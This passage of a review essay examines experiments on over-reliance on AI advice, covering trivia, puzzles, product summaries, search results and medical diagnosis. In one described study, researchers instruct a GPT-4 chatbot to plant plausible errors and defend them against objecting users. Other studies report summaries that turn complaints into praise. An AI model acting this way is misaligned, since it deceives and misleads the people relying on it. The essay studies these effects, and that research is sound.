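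In Study 1a, some participants could put the questions to the model live. They declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for participants without the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with recorded answers. Access to these answers lowered the rate of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%.

Participants in these two studies lost nothing for a wrong guess, so they had no reason to decline to answer. In the next three, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of this before every question. Study 4 kept the reminders and also displayed the AI's answer automatically, rather than only when people asked for it.

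| | Money at stake | "I don't know": without AI | with AI | Correct: without AI | with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI's wrong answers replaced correct ones as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the Study 4 condition without money, the share of wrong answers rose from about 38% to 92%. Roughly 33 points of the increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 20 points from people who would otherwise have been right. Participants in this group came close to copying everything they saw. They scored 7%, while a person who copied every suggestion would have scored about 6%, because at least one of the 18 recorded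 answers, a green turtle, counted as acceptable.

Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 in the group without AI and 75.9 in the group with it. Some people in the unaided group had just said they didn't know, but too few to explain the 46-point gap. Asking about confidence may itself have affected how people answered, since those without AI declined to answer much less often in Study 2 than in the other studies.

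Money made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions in Study 3, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake) and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would encourage people to admit ignorance and that having the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no such weakening in any of the three studies. In Study 3, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without the AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that was not significant. The effect of money was small compared with that of the AI. Under the payment rule, an average paid participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents without the AI and 36 cents with it.

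Copying the AI's answers could have been sensible, because the participants had no way of knowing that the advice was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the high error rate rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but whether copying was sensible depends on how reliable a participant believed the AI to be. Someone who believed it had a probability *p* of being right would expect to earn 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents by copying its answer, which is more than the zero for declining whenever *p* is above one half. It was therefore sensible for a person who thought the AI was right 60% of the time to copy it.

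Her mistake was to think so about obscure details in films. Collins raised the same objection to calling deference "anchoring", and it applies to the puzzles too. Experimenters who control the errors can show that advice harmed people, but they can't call the reliance irrational without knowing what people believed about the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust as one of several explanations that they couldn't separate. An answer on the screen might also make people less reluctant to commit to one, or read so smoothly that it cuts short the doubt that would normally make them pause.

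Which explanation is right makes little practical difference to the volunteer. If the draft supplies a deadline that she would otherwise have left blank and asked a colleague about, the tenant bears the risk that it is wrong.

### How heavy over-reliance looks on screen

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports an experiment closer to office work than questions about films or puzzles, which have one short answer each. In it, 77 people from two universities used a GPT-4 chatbot for three kinds of task. The experimenters instructed the chatbot to slip in plausible errors and to defend them if anyone objected.

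Participants ranked 15 objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave them a bad ranking and justified it, for example by explaining why matches would be crucial on the moon. Participants did worse with its help than alone. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, using a chatbot summary that contained 11 errors. One error was that sneezing flushes out cells; according to the article, it flushes out particulates. They also planned a trip to Copenhagen from suggestions containing 20 false details, including wrong admission prices, which they could check online.

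Software recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and paste, and the experimenters searched these records for patterns that went with keeping many or few of the errors. On the trip plan, people who kept many errors often copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, usually whole paragraphs. People who kept few pasted less and edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read its answer once and finished on their own, while people who kept many errors went back to the answer for one object after another.

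Nine people on the ranking task paused and then questioned the chatbot's answer. One objected that there is no air on the moon. Their doubts were justified, but the chatbot had been instructed to defend the error, and they ended up relying on it heavily. One participant wrote of such an exchange that "it convinced me."

The link between pasting and over-reliance is partly built into the measure, because copying a paragraph full of errors is nearly the same as keeping the errors. Reading the task first is a more interesting sign, but we can't tell whether it protects people or is just something careful people do. The instructions may also have encouraged reliance, because they told participants to complete the tasks with the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes for each. A chatbot instructed to stick to its answers is also an extreme case. Ordinary chatbots sometimes correct themselves when a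 user objects, though they also sometimes abandon a right answer.

### Would people catch rarer errors?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on half the puzzles, and the film advice was wrong almost every time. Most people would soon stop using a tool that was wrong that often. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports a test by the company Oumi, which ran 4,326 Google searches and checked the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its results. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google disputes these figures, partly because it says some of the reference answers were incorrect.

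Newer models would also have spoiled the film experiment. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues put their six questions to three of them. The researchers judged five of the six answers acceptable for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed the question about the car that the heroine drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix*, Claude answered that it changes from album to album and declined to pick one. Step 3.5 Flash had named a boar, a crocodile and a wolf.

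So we can't use these experiments to estimate how often people are misled in ordinary use. They may still show what happens when a good model is wrong, if people treat rare errors roughly as they treat common ones. But there are three reasons to think people would catch rare errors less often.

Dietvorst and colleagues, in a 2015 paper cited by Shaw and Nave, found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed on an easy task than when it failed on a hard one. Users have little reason to suspect a model that rarely errs, especially on easy questions.

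People also miss things they seldom encounter. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that workers who label data missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one study, they missed more than half when only 10% of items were targets. Those workers weren't checking text from a language model, but a volunteer who has read 40 sound letters in a row is in a similar position.

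The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to identify the legal provision it violated, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher when the AI suggested a plainly irrelevant provision than when its suggestion was wrong but close. If better models mainly stop making absurd mistakes, near misses will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

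On the other hand, planted errors may mislead people more than natural ones, because experimenters choose them to be plausible. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence from mistakes that a model made by itself. On 122 questions where confidence was low, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and didn't change it significantly when the model was wrong. The paper interprets this difference as over-reliance, but it isn't obvious that people were misled if they did no worse than they would have alone. In the puzzle and film experiments, by contrast, people's accuracy fell well below the unaided level.

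Even if people miss every error an AI makes, they end up with fewer wrong answers when its errors are rare. If an AI gets half of 1,000 questions wrong and people adopt 80% of those answers, they adopt 400 wrong answers. If it gets 9% wrong and people adopt all of them, they adopt 90. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. This implies that access to the chatbot improves accuracy overall as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 91% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by about 22 points if they responded as they did in the experiment. If they adopted every wrong answer, it would still rise by about 19.

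This sum treats every question as equally important, as the experiments did. The most that anyone could lose on the film questions was 60 cents, which was more than the base payment of 30 pence but still small. Larger stakes might lead people to check elsewhere or admit ignorance more often, but they wouldn't supply missing knowledge. In Studies 3 and 4, money didn't improve the accuracy of people who had no AI. The gains and losses in the volunteer's work also differ in size, since a good draft may save her an hour while a wrong deadline could cost the tenant the whole deposit.

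## Experiments on AI summaries and when they are seen

In the puzzle and film experiments, people with an AI had information that the unaided group lacked, so anyone who moved towards its answer could have been learning, deferring or anchoring. Giving everyone the same material and varying only the order in which they read it removes much of this ambiguity, because both groups finish with the same information and, on average, the same trust in the model.

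The experimenter has to compare final judgements, though, because the steps on the way can differ without any bias. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, evidence adds up like this:

final log odds = starting log odds + effect of the first source + further effect of the second source, given the first

Whether someone reads a summary before or after the reviews changes how much each one moves their rating, but not the total change. For example, a shopper might rate a camera 4 out of 5 from its description, then 2 after reading some bad reviews. A faithful summary of those reviews adds nothing new at that point, so she stays at 2. If she reads the summary first, she might drop to 2.5, then to 2 after the reviews. The summary lowers her rating by 1.5 points when she reads it first and not at all when she reads it last.

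### Product reviews and their summary

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 278 people in the United States. Participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some rubbish bags. They rated each product from its Amazon description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. Each time, they rated their attitude to the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either summaries first or reviews first for all four products.

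The experimenters took real summaries from Amazon's "Customers say" section and edited them by hand into positive and negative versions. For example, a camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were written by real customers and were either positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two stars). Every participant saw all four combinations of summary and reviews, so the summary contradicted the reviews for half the products.

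On average, a summary moved both ratings about 0.6 points in its own direction. Wang and colleagues found no overall difference in influence between summaries and reviews, though they had predicted that summaries would have more. Where the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones, especially when they came first. The coefficients imply these average movements in attitude, in points towards the summary:

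| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

So nearly all of the order effect comes from negative summaries. This may be partly because the rating scale has a maximum. Sellers write product descriptions to please, so most people who had read only the description probably gave a high first rating, which a negative summary could lower much more than a positive one could raise. People who had already read bad reviews started lower, so a negative summary had less room to reduce their ratings. The statistical model can't correct for this because it adjusts for the earlier rating in the same way for positive and negative summaries.

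### Anchoring, or nothing new to learn?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's judgement. In their main test, ratings moved further towards the sources when the summary came first, with coefficients of 0.250 for attitude and 0.221 for purchase intent. These figures pool the movement caused by summaries and reviews. The coefficients for summaries alone are 0.503 and 0.442, about twice as large, because reviews moved ratings about equally in either position.

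This result is odd if people anchor on whatever they see first. Reviews should then also have moved people more when they came first, and the two effects would have largely cancelled in the pooled figure. The rival explanation, as in the camera example, is that a summary adds little when seen after its sources. This explanation also predicts the difference between summaries and reviews. Reviews contain details that a summary leaves out, such as a shutter that jammed during a photo shoot, so they still add something when they come second.

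But redundancy can't fully explain the result either. The summaries in this experiment described customers in general, and half of them contradicted the four reviews on the screen, so those should have told people something new. By a rough calculation from the coefficients, a contradicting summary that came after the reviews moved people only about 0.2 points further than an agreeing one. People seem to have discounted the summary once they had read other customers' own words. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." If a summary does cover hundreds of reviews, someone who trusts four of them over it may be giving it too little weight.

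Reviews had the same average effect whether people read them before or after the summary, but a summary read first may still have influenced people. When the summary came first, reviews that agreed with it changed people's views little, while reviews that contradicted it changed them a lot. Together, these could average out to the same effect as reviews read before the summary.

Wang and colleagues analysed the change in attitudes at each stage rather than the final ratings, but their coefficients allow a rough estimate of the summary's effect on the final ratings in each order. When the summary came first, a positive version instead of a negative one raised attitudes by about 1.8 points at that stage (1.48 + 0.30). Reading the reviews then reduced this difference by about 1.3 points, leaving about 0.4 points in the final rating. The 1.3 is about twice the published effect of contradiction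 on reviews (0.672), because that figure is averaged over both orders, while the effect can only have arisen among the roughly half of the sample who had already seen the summary. When the summary came last, the difference between the positive and negative versions was about 0.8 points. The corresponding estimates for purchase intent are almost identical to these two final differences.

The summary therefore affected the final ratings no more when it came first, and perhaps less. The estimate is crude, and the gap between 0.4 and 0.8 could be due to chance. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a summary makes a strong first impression, but not that the impression lasts through four reviews.

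### What people thought had helped them

After each product, participants ranked the description, summary and reviews by helpfulness. Reviews had the best average rank, at 1.33, against 2.31 for descriptions and 2.36 for summaries. People ranked the summary above the reviews 15.6% of the time, although it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance and suggest that warnings meant to make people more sceptical of AI may not address the problem, since these people were already sceptical.

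The comparison is less damning than it looks, because it measures influence by movement at each stage, so anything the two sources had in common counts towards whichever came first. If a summary moved someone down by two points and the reviews then convinced her that the complaints were real, she could reasonably say that the reviews had helped her more. The ranking agreed with the measured influence in about two thirds of cases. When it didn't, people were about five times as likely to have underrated the summary as to have overrated it.

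None of this shows over-reliance in the strict sense, because the products had no correct rating. A few comments are relevant to lay users, though. One participant said they felt they lacked information because they knew little about cameras, even though the summary and the reviews were both very positive.

### Top or middle of a search page

A larger experiment did compare final judgements. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the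 harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page and contained only information already in the results.

The one-sided summary shifted attitudes by nearly 0.4 points on a six-point scale compared with no summary, even though it added no information. Its position had a smaller effect. Moving a harm summary from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.26 points, and moving a benefit summary shifted them by 0.15 points, which was not significant by itself. Across both types of summary, position explained about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes and had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

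Xu and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that summaries at the top of the page would persuade more through anchoring, and the attitude data fit this prediction. Attention would produce the same pattern, because people skimming a page are more likely to read what is at the top. Participants spent similar amounts of time on pages with and without a summary, but that doesn't show which parts they read. They also couldn't click on any result, and half finished the whole study in under five minutes.

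Knowledge of the topic seemed to matter for benefit summaries but not for harm summaries. Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among participants who said they were unfamiliar with the topic. They rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced their ratings.

### Working alone before the model or after it

An office worker who uses a chatbot usually has to produce something of her own, so she can consult it before or after starting her own work, as well as before or after reading the sources. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30. Some could use a chatbot only in the first third of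 the time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The researchers scored the essays mainly on how many good arguments people had drawn from the documents.

Given 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. Given 30 minutes, those who began alone did better, whether or not they got the chatbot later. The extra time helped people who began alone a great deal but hardly helped those who started with the chatbot.

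In the longer session, people with early access lost the chatbot after 10 minutes and had 20 left to read, reconsider and rewrite. Anchoring would mean that they kept building on the chatbot's first version of the problem. But people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents, so they may have read them less carefully rather than read them and adjusted too little. Essay quality scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure whether people moved towards the chatbot's position. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they probably didn't know that the timing had made a difference.

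One trial with experts found no significant difference in scores between those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and those who saw it after. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a purpose-built AI system or with conventional resources only. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, those who gave their own assessment first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%.

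This result is weaker evidence against anchoring than it appears, because the two groups didn't see the same advice. When the AI answered second, it had been given the clinician's assessment and often repeated it, despite instructions to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a later check of 58 cases found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first. So clinicians who went first formed their own view, but often didn't get an independent second opinion. Average scores could also hide an order effect, if seeing the AI's answer first led some clinicians to copy its mistakes and kept others from making their own.

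### Summaries that change the verdict

In the shopping experiment, four reviews could largely undo the first impression left by a summary, but only because every participant had to read them. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in their search results click on fewer links. If someone reads only the summary, the order of summary and reviews doesn't matter, and the accuracy of their impression depends on whether the summary is faithful.

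Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often LLM summaries change the sentiment of the original text. They had six models summarise 1,000 reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 26.42% of cases across both kinds of text, and in about 22% for product reviews alone. The models were old or fairly small, among them GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B, and none was a leading model even in 2025. Two of the models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the label more often than most of the older ones.

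Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini agreed with customers' own star ratings on 92% of a test set of reviews. If it erred independently on a review and on its summary, the two labels would differ in up to 15% of pairs even where the summary had changed nothing. Its errors on the two texts are likely to be related, which would lower that figure, but three of the four models tested first had rates of change of only 14.5% to 16% on reviews. A peer reviewer also complained that the paper didn't compare the models with human summarisers, who change tone too. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never write summaries on the scale at which companies now use models.

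The same reviewer objected that nobody had tested whether the changes affect decisions, and the team added an experiment with 70 people. Participants read either neutral or negative original reviews, or model summaries that had wrongly turned such reviews positive. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two makers of the same product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summary and 52.3% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

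According to the paper's abstract, people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of this kind. The 32 is a difference in percentage points; the relative increase is about 60%. More importantly, the claim seems to cover summaries in general, but the experimenters had picked ones with extreme changes, as UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* makes clear. People can be expected to prefer a product when complaints about it have been turned into praise. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the changed verdict from the effect of replacing a customer's rambling prose with a tidy paragraph. Including a group that read faithful summaries would have separated them.

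Such reversals are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks the changes down for the first four models. Each turned about 4% of product reviews from neutral or negative to positive. All four more often toned down a positive review to a neutral summary, in 6% to 7% of cases for three models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. If a reversal raises purchases by 31 points and happens in 4% of summaries, it adds a little over one point to purchases across all summaries, and the toned-down praise probably offsets some of that. A shopper who reads only a reversed summary still faces the full effect.

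## Health trials with the public and with doctors

Health trials can cover the whole process of using a chatbot. Unlike a shopper with the product page in front of her, someone with a bad headache has to work out what to tell the chatbot before it can help, and then what to do with the reply. Doctors can settle the right answers in advance, and researchers can test people who know little medicine as well as people who practise it.

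### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with the public, which ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider in each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

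The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes one scenario in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out and another in which a new mother feels constantly out of breath. The conditions behind the ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the ones that mattered.

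Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use one of three 2024-era models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. In each of at most two scenarios, participants chose a next step and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

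The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved, and later checked the models' replies to participants.

| | Relevant condition, given the full text | Right next step, given the full text | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

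People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the model users succeeded, those odds imply that about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the conditions that the doctors had flagged as dangerous to miss.

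Chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Across all groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both questions, but they did worse on the first.

### Where the right answers got lost

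Some of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Similarly, when the volunteer at the housing charity requests a letter, she may leave out the date the landlord registered the deposit because she doesn't know that it matters.

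The chatbots also made mistakes. Two started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In the worst case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

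On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time from the full text and 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 points. A larger drop, of at least 34 more points, came between the conversations and the participants' final answers, when the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition but the participant didn't write it down. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes the gap to users' difficulty in supplying context, but that can explain only the first drop.

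An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison with models working alone "somewhat misleading", because people with expertise had probably written the queries given to those models. The objection has some merit, since patients at home don't have a written list of symptoms that three doctors have revised. But it doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, where the chatbots look worst.

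### Too little reliance, or too little discrimination?

Part of this result is under-reliance, because participants failed to use correct suggestions from the chatbot. If they had simply anchored on its output and copied down every condition it mentioned, they would have been right about 69% of the time, twice as often as they actually were, since one match with the doctors' list was enough and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

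This doesn't show that participants distrusted the chatbot. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named about two fifths fewer, an average of 1.33, but their lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions on the doctors' list. Some of the wrong conditions they named must have come from the chatbot, although the published figures don't trace each one to its source. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back information to test the model.

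Anchoring may be hard to see here because of the form of the advice. A letter that demands 1,200 pounds gives a single figure, but when a chatbot offers two or three possible illnesses, the reader has to choose between them, and a reader with no medical knowledge has little basis for doing so. Users also influenced the chatbot. Several asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered it towards a guess they had already made.

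The trial has the usual weakness of acted scenarios. Nobody was in pain or afraid, and a person with real symptoms can notice things that no text mentions. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, but their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Since 60.7% is still well below 95%, some of the loss seems to come from doing the task through conversation, whether the patient is a person or a model.

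### Lay readers and finished answers

Other studies show people a finished answer instead of having them converse with a model. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar et al. (2024) asked 300 people without medical training to rate answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would act on them.

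The accurate AI answers got higher ratings than the inaccurate ones, so readers did notice accuracy or something that goes with it, but the difference seems to have been too small to warn anybody off the inaccurate answers. The standard of comparison also matters, because a doctor's hurried reply on a website may be correct and still read worse than three full paragraphs from a model.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how five physicians and ten lay people rated replies by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the lay readers liked all three about equally. Lay readers also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. This is only a hint, since there were just ten lay raters,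 mostly around 25 years old, but it raises the concern that editing a draft to make it easier to read could make it less accurate or complete.

What people do with an answer matters more than how they rate it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 623 lay people photographs of skin and asked whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier's verdict accompanied each image and was right for ten of each person's twelve. Some people saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4V was used to justify the classifier's verdict whether or not it was right, so its explanations were as fluent for wrong verdicts as for right ones.

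| | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With prose explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations made people follow the classifier more in both cases. When the classifier was right, even explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor persuaded people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Psychologists would expect this if readers judge a text by how easily it reads. An explanation that mentions an "irregular border" also tells people what to look for in a blurry image, and they may then find it.

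Yet the people who read the explanation did best overall. Based on the figures in the table, the explanation improves average accuracy whenever the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time, even though it doesn't help anyone tell the classifier's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't for skin cancer. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Half the images showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

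### Trained doctors and planted errors

Doctors can check a diagnosis against what they know, and some have also learned how language models go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically.

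Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference works. For half the physicians, the experimenters put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Blinded assessors marked each answer for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. About 70% of the physicians in each group looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

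Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. These averages include three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected scores only on the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

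The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 28-point gap hard to interpret. On the three altered cases, one group received bad advice in place of good advice, so some of the gap may come from missing the good advice and the rest from harm done by the errors. Shaw and Nave could separate these two effects in the puzzle experiments because those included an unaided group. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the harm a good deal or not at all. The trial does establish that wrong advice can still affect doctors who have taken the 20-hour course, even when they don't have to read it.

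### Help that worked, with errors inside it

Several trials found large benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three cases of joint and autoimmune disease. Half used books and websites. The others did the same, then entered the case into ChatGPT-4o and answered again. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group and 71.6% for the model alone.

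In the second case, the share of students in the ChatGPT group with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% to 52.9% after they used the model. The patient was a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms for four months, and the right diagnosis was rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Only one of the 34 students had made that their main diagnosis beforehand, but 13 did afterwards. A comparison with the control group alone would have hidden this drop, because the control group's accuracy on the same case was only 55.9%.

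Two students whose initial diagnosis was correct asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease, and kept their diagnosis. They only needed to know that a disease with "juvenile" in its name might have an age limit and that a 20-year-old might be over it, which didn't require knowing more rheumatology than the model.

Roemer and colleagues report over-reliance on 8 of the 29 occasions when the model was wrong (28%). Since 13 students gave the juvenile disease as their final answer, the 8 are probably only those who gave up a correct answer. Nearly all of the 29 errors came from this one case, so the figure is weak evidence of how students would handle a different mistake. The results on confidence are more informative. Before using the model, the more confident students were more often right. Afterwards, students were more confident on average, but the more confident ones were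 no longer more often right.

Practising doctors give up correct answers at a similar rate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and abandoned their own correct answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong. They were apparently better at telling good advice from bad than people in the puzzle experiments, though the puzzle figures also count those who would have agreed with the chatbot anyway. The physicians became worse at this when the model's answer came with a supporting citation, because they accepted more of its correct answers but resisted only 35% of its wrong ones, instead of 92%.

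People sometimes make the same mistake as a model without having copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) deal with this problem in a study of family doctors, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. They had 13 doctors interview simulated patients by voice in 260 difficult consultations. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations where they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% where they couldn't.

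When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Agreement alone therefore overstates over-reliance, because seeing the suggestion could have caused only the 17-percentage-point difference, which was not statistically significant. The study team's affiliations include the assistant's maker, and the team chose unusually hard cases.

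Access to a good model doesn't guarantee any benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Like Bean's participants, the doctors with GPT-4 left much of what it offered unused.

### How far experience protects

The most often quoted figures on the effect of experience come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) appraises in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The experiment did not involve a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all levels of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the moderately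 experienced did only slightly better at 24.8%, while the very experienced got 45.5%. Even for the very experienced, accuracy was about 37 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong.

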